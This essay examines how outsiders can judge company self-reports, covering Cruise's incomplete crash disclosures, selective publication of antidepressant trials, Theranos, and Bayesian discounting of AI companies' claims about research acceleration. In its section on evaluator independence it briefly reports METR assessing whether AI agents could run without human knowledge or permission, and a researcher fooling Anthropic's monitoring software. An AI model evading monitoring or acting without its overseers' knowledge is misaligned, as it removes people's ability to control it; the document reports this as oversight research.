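A compulsory count of takeovers was therefore more informative than the advertisement, but companies could still influence it. They chose where to test, and takeovers are more common on city streets than in quiet suburbs. They also had to judge which takeovers to report. If a nervous driver grabbed the wheel and a later simulation suggested that the car would have driven safely without help, the company could argue that the takeover had not been necessary for safety.

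Suppose a self-driving car needs a human to take over once every 500 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs, and never improves. The company drives 100,000 miles a year. In the second year it moves most of its testing to the suburbs, and it may also decide that half the takeovers were unnecessary.

| | City miles | Suburban miles | Takeovers | Reported | Miles per reported disengagement |
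|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50,000 | 50,000 | 105 | 105 | 950 |
| Second year, new routes | 20,000 | 80,000 | 48 | 48 | 2,080 |
| Second year, new routes and narrower definition | 20,000 | 80,000 | 48 | 24 | 4,170 |

The published figure more than quadruples even though the car drives exactly as before. Reporting city and suburban figures separately would reveal the change of routes, but not the change of definition. The measure could also make a careful company look worse if it moved its cars to harder streets to learn more. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

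California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They left out simulations, private roads, testing in other states and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's. They also left out commercial services, so a company's reporting duty ended when its cars began to carry paying passengers. Most duties for AI models, by contrast, begin at release.

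California replaced disengagement reports in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the new measures, which include system failures, hard braking, miles travelled and *immobilisations*, when a car stops in traffic and a person has to move it. Braking counts as hard when a car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing by more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The car's sensors can record that without anyone judging whether the braking was necessary. Companies still have some room to choose, because the rule covers only test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

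### What Cruise told regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. It found that at 3:45 the next morning an engineering director told colleagues on Slack that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company began briefing officials. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions, so what each audience learned depended largely on whether the video played properly.

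| Audience | What Cruise showed on 3 October | When they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Federal road-safety agency (NHTSA) | A video that cut out after the impact | That afternoon or later, from a copy Cruise sent |
| DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | Later, from another agency |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without technical trouble | During the meeting |
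| Reporters | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her | 6 October, when Forbes quoted a local politician |

The same director presented the video at all three official meetings. City officials watched it several times. One asked whether the car was really moving with the woman still under it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. Most of the Cruise staff who met the DMV recalled playing the full video there too, but a forensic check of the director's computer was inconclusive. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage Cruise showed the agency ended when the car first stopped.

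Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, although the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise added this fact on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to.

Cruise had a reason to keep the briefing short. It had already arranged to meet the DMV's director that day to discuss expanding its fleet. Its executives were also preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. Correcting those reports was legitimate, but Cruise emphasised the part of the accident that cleared it and left out the rest.

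The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October, as California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) records. The fines came later:

- California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500 for going 15 days without giving it a full account, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*. This was the legal maximum.
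- Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over its federal crash reports and to file extra safety reports for two years, under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. By then it had also added missing details to its reports on four other crashes.
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced.

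The fines came to about $2.1 million. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more, because it never regained permission to run driverless cars in California. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

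Neither conclusion settles the question. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators, though its report included messages that embarrassed its clients. Cruise had good reason to accept the prosecutors' wording because the deal let it avoid a trial.

The strongest evidence against a plan to hide the dragging is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the first incomplete report. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted that report, and later filed the second one alone after misreading a colleague's message. But the company's lawyers knew about the dragging and approved the first report. Two interviewees also gave second-hand accounts of an employee's relief after the DMV meeting, which one of them recalled as "phew, DMV didn't notice". So even investigators with access to nearly everything couldn't agree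 on a motive. Outsiders who have only an AI company's public statements would probably find its motives harder to judge.

### Why Waymo's crash figures are more credible

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, publishes its crash data for anyone to download. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would typically have caused about 26.

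These results favor Waymo, and its own staff wrote the first paper. The results are credible mainly because other people keep records of the same events. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the reports, and they can be penalized for leaving something out, as Cruise was. Police, hospitals and insurers also keep their own records. If Waymo omitted a serious crash, a researcher could find it by comparing Waymo's data with the NHTSA reports. Peer review adds less credibility, because reviewers usually check the method and can't easily tell whether crashes are missing.

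Waymo still chooses the human benchmark, and that choice matters most for minor crashes, which human drivers often fail to report. Despite its openness, the company persuaded a court in 2022 to keep parts of its permit application secret, including details of how its cars handle emergencies. The crash data also left out some failures, such as cars stalling in traffic. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV knew about these stalls only from social media and news reports.

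### How far the comparison with AI research goes

AI companies have even more freedom to choose their measures than California gave carmakers. OpenAI, for example, defined its "research intern" only when it announced that it had succeeded. Officials also depend on companies in both industries. After a tense meeting with the DMV, a Cruise vice-president told colleagues that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate". METR similarly had to use Anthropic's own test scores for unreleased models.

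The main difference is that self-driving cars fail in public. Firefighters had to lift the Cruise car off the pedestrian, and people outside the company soon knew that it had dragged her. If an AI company understates its research acceleration, no accident brings in emergency services or insurers. Outsiders can also count miles and crashes without the company's help, but they have no agreed unit for how much research AI has made possible.

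Tesla's video is therefore a closer parallel than Cruise's accident. The failed test runs took place among employees, and Elluswamy testified nearly six years after the video's release. The lawyer could question him only because a driver had died and his family had sued. A false figure for research acceleration would rarely injure anyone who could bring such a case. The most likely plaintiff would be a shareholder who had lost money, and Anthropic has had public shareholders only since November 2026.

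## Drug trials and Theranos, where failures went unreported

A drug company can choose not to publish a disappointing trial result in a medical journal. Researchers know how often this used to happen with antidepressants because companies had to send their results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale.

### Two records of the same trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with the journal articles about them. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

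| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 94% of which seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA's figure was 51%. For 11 of the articles, the company's original main outcome showed no significant benefit. Nine of these articles omitted that outcome, and two gave more prominence to a better result.

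The journal articles also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's *effect size*, the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by how much patients' results vary. Overall, it was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. If results follow a bell curve, the average patient on the drug did better than 62% of those on placebo according to the files, and better than 66% according to the journals. In the FDA's data, the published trials alone had an effect size of 0.37, so a little over half of the inflation came from leaving out unpublished trials and the rest from how the articles reported the published ones.

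All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team pooled their trials. The team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. It also ignored articles that covered several trials, so some of the "unpublished" results had probably appeared in those articles.

The comparison was possible because a company must tell the FDA about every trial it intends to use in an application. Before the trial, it submits a *protocol*, which names the main outcome and the method of analysis. Later it submits the results and raw data, which the FDA's statisticians check. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the FDA or choose a new main outcome afterwards. Turner had been an FDA medical reviewer. For the eight older drugs, the team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

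*Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (Kirsch and colleagues, 2008) found that even the documents the FDA released lacked the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat placebo.

### How Study 329 became a success

SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began Study 329 in 1994 to test paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on depressed adolescents. For eight weeks, 93 of them took paroxetine, 95 took an older drug and 87 took a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The protocol's two main outcomes were the fall in a patient's score on a standard depression scale and the share of patients whose score at least halved or fell to 8 or below. The company considered a difference of 4 points large enough to matter to patients.

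Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on any outcome in the protocol. It did so on four outcomes outside the protocol. A 2001 article in a leading child psychiatry journal relied on those four to conclude that the drug was effective and safe. The company said it had chosen them about two months before it learned which treatment each patient had received. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, report that they repeatedly asked GSK for the document showing this and never got it.

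The company's internal report on the trial compared the groups on 28 measures. If a drug does nothing and each measure has a 5% chance of a false success, testing 28 unrelated measures gives a 76% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.95²⁸). Testing two measures fixed in advance gives about a 10% chance. Measures of depression tend to rise and fall together, so the real difference is smaller, but a company that can choose its outcome late is still much more likely to find a favorable one.

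The article also understated the harms. It reported suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in five patients on paroxetine and one on placebo, mostly under the label "emotional lability". The company's internal report listed seven patients on paroxetine and one on placebo. Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 and two, including patients who were coming off the drugs.

In this case, outsiders eventually saw evidence of the motive. In 2004 the Canadian Medical Association Journal reported on an internal company document from 1998 that called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work. *Our Censored Journals*, a critic's account of the company's documents, says the company planned to publish only the "positive" aspects of the data.

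The academics who signed the article may still have believed it. GSK maintained that the article reflected their "honestly-held views", and the lead author, Martin Keller, defended its conclusions in an email quoted in The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015).

In 2012, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a settlement with GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) covering several drugs (*GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*). GSK pleaded guilty to selling Paxil with false and misleading labelling about its use in patients under 18. Prosecutors also alleged that GSK had helped prepare a misleading article about one Paxil trial and had withheld the results of two others in which the drug failed to help young patients.

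Three years later, Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed Study 329 and found paroxetine ineffective and unsafe for adolescents. GSK had given them access to about 77,000 pages of patient records, but only through a remote computer system so slow to use that they checked the records of just 93 of the 275 patients. Two members of the team had worked for people suing GSK, which may have biased them. To limit any bias, the team followed GSK's original protocol and published its data. The team's figures for how well the drugs worked matched those in GSK's internal report, so GSK had always had evidence that paroxetine didn't work in the trial.

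The journal did not add a warning to the article until September 2025, weeks after a lawyer sued to have the article withdrawn, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then other publications had cited it 451 times. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026, and Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that the journal was still reviewing the article.

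### Registering trials in advance

Few people read the FDA's files, so the files didn't help doctors choose drugs. As a remedy, the US government opened a public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 law required registration for many trials and required companies to post their results.

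Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials that the FDA had not judged positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

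Their list of trials also suggests that registration itself helped get results published. All 22 trials with a registration number were published in a journal in some form, though one article merged two failed trials into a single apparent success. Six of the eight trials without a number were never published in a journal. But some of those eight may have been older, from a time when companies felt less pressure to publish.

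Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a sharper change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. (This is the health researcher Robert Kaplan, not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.) Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered before publication, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which were registered, only two (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 showed a benefit on some other heart-related measure, so without a declared main outcome, researchers might have reported nearly half of them as successes.

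The timing doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that later trials used tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing its trials. Their table also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so researchers must have registered many of them partway through. Registration could still have stopped those researchers from changing the main outcome at the end, but it could not have shaped the trials from the start.

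Many companies and researchers still don't report their trial results. The FDA found that 29.6% of the trials covered by the law had missed their reporting requirements, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. On 30 March, the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. It seldom takes stronger action. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Turner and colleagues noted that by 2022 the FDA had left more than $5 billion in possible fines uncollected.

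The register has been of some use despite weak enforcement. It showed which trials had finished and which results were missing, so the FDA could write to those 2,200 companies and researchers.

### Theranos and its borrowed machines

Theranos, a Californian start-up that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It raised more than $700 million, and by 2014 investors valued it at $9 billion. But its own device could perform only about a dozen of the more than 200 kinds of test it sold. It ran the rest on other companies' machines, some of which it had modified to accept small samples.

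Investors visiting Theranos often gave blood from a finger and saw the company's device. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, Theranos then tested some of these samples on other manufacturers' machines, because its own could not do all the tests it had offered. At Holmes's trial, a former manager described demonstration software that hid the device's error messages. The visitors received real test results, so the demonstrations seemed to succeed, but they were misleading about which machine had produced the results.

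Holmes told the jury that Theranos had kept its changes to the Siemens machines a trade secret because Siemens or another large manufacturer could have copied them. The changes were real, and rivals might have wanted them. But keeping them secret also concealed that Theranos's main invention did not work well enough to use. Theranos could have told investors that it relied on other companies' machines without explaining how it had changed them.

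Outside checks could have exposed the problem, but Theranos evaded them. Holmes added the logos of the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough to favourable reports on the technology, then sent the reports to investors. American laboratories must also regularly test samples from an outside body, using the same methods they use for patients. Former employees said Theranos tested some of these samples on both its own device and standard machines, got different results, and reported only those from the standard machines.

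In February 2015, before the scandal, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, pointed out in the medical journal JAMA that Theranos had published almost nothing in the scientific literature. The lack of publications was a good reason for suspicion, but it didn't show what the company was hiding.

Insiders reported the failures at Theranos. Tyler Shultz, a young employee whose grandfather sat on the board, complained to New York's health department in 2014. A former laboratory director talked to John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, who published his first article on the company in October 2015. Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, wrote to the federal regulator, and its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger. Shultz's family reportedly spent more than $400,000 on lawyers after Theranos accused him of revealing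 its secrets.

Theranos's investors lost nearly all the money they had put in. The family behind Walmart had invested about $150 million, Rupert Murdoch about $125 million, and the family of Betsy DeVos, a former US education secretary, about $100 million. In 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Ramesh Balwani, the company's former president, of fraud, and a judge later ordered them to repay $452 million. Holmes's jury could compare specific claims with laboratory and financial records, as investigators did in the AI-washing cases.

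### What a register of AI research would contain

No company has to announce a study of research acceleration before it begins, so outsiders can't tell how many unfavourable results are missing. Suppose a company runs ten studies of researcher uplift, where the true uplift is 1.5 and chance error gives the results a standard deviation of 0.4. The three highest results can be expected to average about 1.9, and the three lowest about 1.1. The company could publish the high ones to attract recruits or the low ones to calm a regulator, and every figure would be genuine. If it had registered all ten studies, readers would know that seven were missing and could draw the sceptical conclusion that Milgrom recommends.

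A registry entry would name the question, the people or models in the study, the measure, the comparison and the date the results are due. If Anthropic had registered its April survey, it would have had to define "productive" before it knew the answer was 4. OpenAI could register a pass mark now for the automated AI researcher it aims to have by March 2028.

The greatest obstacle is that nobody can make AI companies take part. Drug companies register trials because they need the FDA to let them sell a drug and journals to publish the results. An AI company needs no comparable approval to use a model in its own research, and it can announce results on its own website. Large investors could insist on registration before they buy shares, but they may prefer to back the company with the most exciting claims.

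Registration could also expose trade secrets, since rivals might learn from a study's title which methods a company is trying. A patent usually protects a new drug by the time large trials start, while an AI training method may have no protection except secrecy. Sealing the entries with a cryptographic hash would help, but a company could then seal ten different forecasts and later open only the correct one. To prevent this, the register would have to show how many entries each company had sealed and require the company to open all of them by a fixed date.

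Much of the evidence about AI research comes from counts of code and experiments that companies collect automatically, not from planned studies, so companies can look at the numbers before deciding what to register. They could avoid this by committing in January to which figures they will publish for the next six months. Even then, a benchmark might become too easy before the period ended, or staff might refuse to work without AI, as METR's developers did. So a company would need to be allowed to change its plan, but the register should keep the old version and the date of the change.

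A register would also need protection against what Theranos did with its outside samples. A company could register an honest study of its public model while its researchers used a much stronger one, so each entry should identify the model studied and disclose whether staff had access to a better one.

A register can show that a result is missing, but Turner and colleagues could report the missing results only because the FDA had its own copies. The confidential risk summaries that AI companies file under state law could serve the same purpose if they covered research acceleration. But the state would have to let outsiders read the summaries so they could compare them with the companies' public claims. Perhaps it could do this after a few years, when the models would be too old for the details to help a competitor.

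## How an outsider should discount what companies say

Unlike the FDA, which had its own copy of the drug companies' results, outsiders have no independent record of what AI companies know about their own research. They can still use *Bayes' rule*, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how far a company's statement should change their minds. The rule is easiest to use with odds.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

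Take the claim that AI has at least doubled the pace at which a company's models improve. An outsider who gives this a 30% chance puts the odds at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. When the company says something, the outsider estimates how probable that statement would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. The first number divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

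To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

Suppose a start-up that is raising money announces that AI has doubled its research speed. It would announce this with probability 0.9 if it were true, and 0.6 even if it were not, because the start-up could probably find some measure that had doubled. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the new odds are 0.64, and the outsider's belief in the doubling rises from 30% to about 39%.

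A company that expects a doubling to bring costly regulation might make the same announcement. It would admit a real doubling only 50% of the time and announce a false one 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, which raises the odds to 4.3 and belief in the doubling to about 81%. The start-up is more likely to announce a real doubling, but its announcement is weaker evidence because it would also often announce a false one.

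These probabilities are guesses, so it helps to try several. If the start-up would boast with probability 0.4 even if its claim were false, its boast raises belief in the claim from 30% to 49%. If it is equally likely to boast whether or not the claim is true, belief stays at 30%.

A reader can multiply likelihood ratios only when the statements are independent. Three independent statements with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise belief to 59%. If all three rest on one staff survey, the second and third add almost nothing. Ten news stories about the same press release also add almost nothing to the release itself.

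### What silence is worth

If the start-up would boast 90% of the time with a doubling and 60% of the time without one, it would stay silent 10% of the time with a doubling and 40% without. Silence is therefore a quarter as likely with a doubling as without one, so it lowers belief in a doubling from 30% to about 10%. This is a bigger change than the boast produced, because silence is more informative when a company usually boasts.

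If a company wants to look slow, however, its silence is evidence that AI has doubled its research speed. Suppose it would publicly deny a doubling 80% of the time if it had not had one, but only 30% of the time if it had, because an outright lie is risky. The probability of silence is then 70% with a doubling and 20% without. Silence is therefore 3.5 times as likely with a doubling, which raises an outsider's belief in one from 30% to 60%.

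Both calculations assume an occasion when the company would normally comment, such as a safety report or a direct question from a journalist. An ordinary week without an announcement is about equally likely either way, so it should not change an outsider's estimate.

### Five questions about a statement

An outsider can estimate the ratio by asking who the statement is for, whether the speaker gains by overstating or understating the speedup, whether the company chose the measure in advance, whether anyone can check the claim, and what the penalty is for a false statement.

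The first two questions are best asked together, because a company gains different things from different listeners. An outsider can also ask whether the company gave someone else a fuller account. As Brinsa pointed out, METR read doubts about Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" that the public did not see.

The other three questions mostly concern how easily a company could make the claim if it were false. The table applies them to the start-up's boast, again starting from 30%.

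| Conditions | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Measure fixed beforehand | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 56% |
| Measure fixed beforehand, and outsiders can check | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 79% |
| Only a heavy penalty for falsehood | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 72% |

Penalties make companies' statements more credible but also less frequent. In the last row, the penalty discourages even some true announcements, because a company that is nearly sure of its figure may still not want to defend it in court.

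### Why a flat discount fails

Discounting every company's figure, as many readers do, works only if all companies exaggerate. Suppose AI speeds up research at one company by a factor of 1.5 and the company reports 2, while at another the true factor is 2 and the company reports 1.5. A reader who cuts both figures by a quarter gets the first right but puts the second at about 1.1, which is further from the truth than the reported figure.

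A reader who doesn't know the direction of the bias should widen the range instead of lowering the estimate. If a company reports a speedup of 1.75 and seems equally likely to be overstating or understating it by 0.5, the true figure is 1.25 or 2.25 and the best single guess is still 1.75. A reader who is 80% sure that the company is overstating should guess 1.45.

Suppose a company that announces a doubling is equally likely to be the eager kind or the reluctant kind. The reader should average the two kinds' probabilities of making the announcement before dividing, which gives 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.325 if it is false. The ratio is about 2.2, which raises belief to 48%, compared with 39% for a company known to be eager and 81% for one known to be reluctant. Because those two figures are so far apart, it helps to find out which kind of company is speaking before arguing about how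 much it exaggerates.

### How independent the evaluators are

METR depends on the companies more for access than for money. METR says it is funded by donations, has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. It took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, though Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. A donor could pay for the tokens instead, but only the company can provide its internal data.

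METR has been unusually open about how this dependence affects its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models and non-public information, including trends in the pace of progress. Unlike under some earlier agreements, they had no right to approve the report. But each could withhold information about itself, and could leave without any announcement, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

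METR stands by its conclusions, but it also wrote that it needs good working relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Leaving out weak claims is good practice, and it biases a report only if weak flattering claims are more likely to be kept. Readers can't tell whether they were.

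METR does publish criticism. It found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Progress Report* describes how one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Since METR has reasons to be gentle, its criticism deserves more weight than its reassurance. If METR published criticism 60% of the time when it was deserved and 5% of the time when it wasn't, a published criticism would multiply the odds that criticism was deserved by 12, while the absence of one would multiply them by about 0.4.

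It is harder to say which way METR might be biased about research acceleration. A startling figure could embarrass a company, but it would also draw attention to METR's work and to the risks its staff worry about. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for evidence of one.

Outside evaluators' access has improved since the spring. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk team and kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

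In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

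The terms also differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work, with OpenAI covering computing costs and approving the staff. The table includes some of Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

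| Assessment | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, spring 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | That there were cuts, which METR noted only if it thought them highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Any non-public information | That there were cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable; staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How cuts affect the conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something |
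| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether limits affected the conclusions |

The last column matters most to an outsider, because a refusal becomes evidence when the evaluator can report it. But the OpenAI assessments cover whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice, not how fast research is going. Transluce's terms would be a poor fit for that question anyway, since the internal-only models are the most likely to be speeding up research.

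An assessor may also depend on a company that could buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down such an offer makes an assessor look independent, but it might be tempted to please the company if it hoped for another offer.

### Insiders and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees often know more than evaluators do. A company can't easily choose which employees will speak, but it can fire them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules for sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

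A week later the three denied this in an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that how people had talked about the firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said "talking to METR" was his job. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

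The denials provide almost no evidence. OpenAI would deny punishing dissent whether or not it had done so, and dismissed employees would usually deny misconduct whether or not they were guilty. The policy in question, the researchers' messages and METR's account of what it received would be far more informative, but OpenAI has not been more specific in public.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make the silence of other employees less reassuring. Imagine that a company has secretly doubled its pace and five employees know. If each has a 20% chance of speaking out, all five stay silent 33% of the time. An outsider who began at 30% and heard nothing could lower that to 12%. If fear cuts each employee's chance of speaking to 5%, they all stay silent 77% of the time, and belief should fall only to 25%. (This assumes that the employees decide independently, and that nobody would invent a doubling.)

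Insiders who do speak can also be biased or poorly informed, so documents are better evidence than their impressions. Those with shares gain from good news, those who have left may have a grievance, and those who work on one part of a model may not know how fast work on the rest is moving.

### Signals from outside the companies

Some evidence doesn't depend on what a company chooses to say about its research.

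| Signal | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Released models' scores on public benchmarks | A steeper trend over several releases | Unreleased models, and whether AI caused the change |
| Prices | More efficient methods, if the same ability gets cheaper faster | Price wars, subsidies and cheaper chips |
| Chip purchases | How much progress more computing power could explain | How the company divides its chips between research and customers |
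| Hiring | Less demand for work that AI can do | The reason: a company short of money also hires less, and one whose researchers have become more productive may hire more |

Revenue is another possible signal. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Todd points out that the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, because Anthropic has been growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3-fold to 4-fold. Even if their growth rates stay at 10-fold and 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold when Anthropic has a tenth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it has half. Todd also cautions that competition can hold prices below what the models are worth to customers.

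None of these signals measures research acceleration, but no company can easily manipulate all of them at once. They are most useful for setting the starting probability (30% in the examples) before hearing the company's claim. They also help check the claim later. If a company says its research speed has doubled, but its released models are still on the old trend line a year later, either it is holding back its best models or the claim was wrong.

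### Proposals for better evidence

Under one proposal, all frontier companies would publish the same measures on fixed dates. Outsiders would then notice a missing figure, and companies could not switch to whichever measure looked best that month. Collecting the data would take little extra work, because the companies already track most of it. The main drawback is that rivals could learn from the published figures.

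The strongest objection is that nobody knows which measures to standardise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for testing them. Cotra would rather see much more concrete evidence published first, so that outside scientists can form their own views and standards can follow. Research acceleration has the same problem, since METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the choice of analysis. Companies could partly avoid this by publishing the underlying test scores, from which anyone could build an index.

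A second proposal is to have independent auditors with the right to publish what they find. METR's work at Anthropic took about 2.5 people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Auditing five companies every three months at that rate would take 550 person-weeks a year, or about a dozen full-time auditors. The industry could easily afford their salaries, but few people have the skills. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development.

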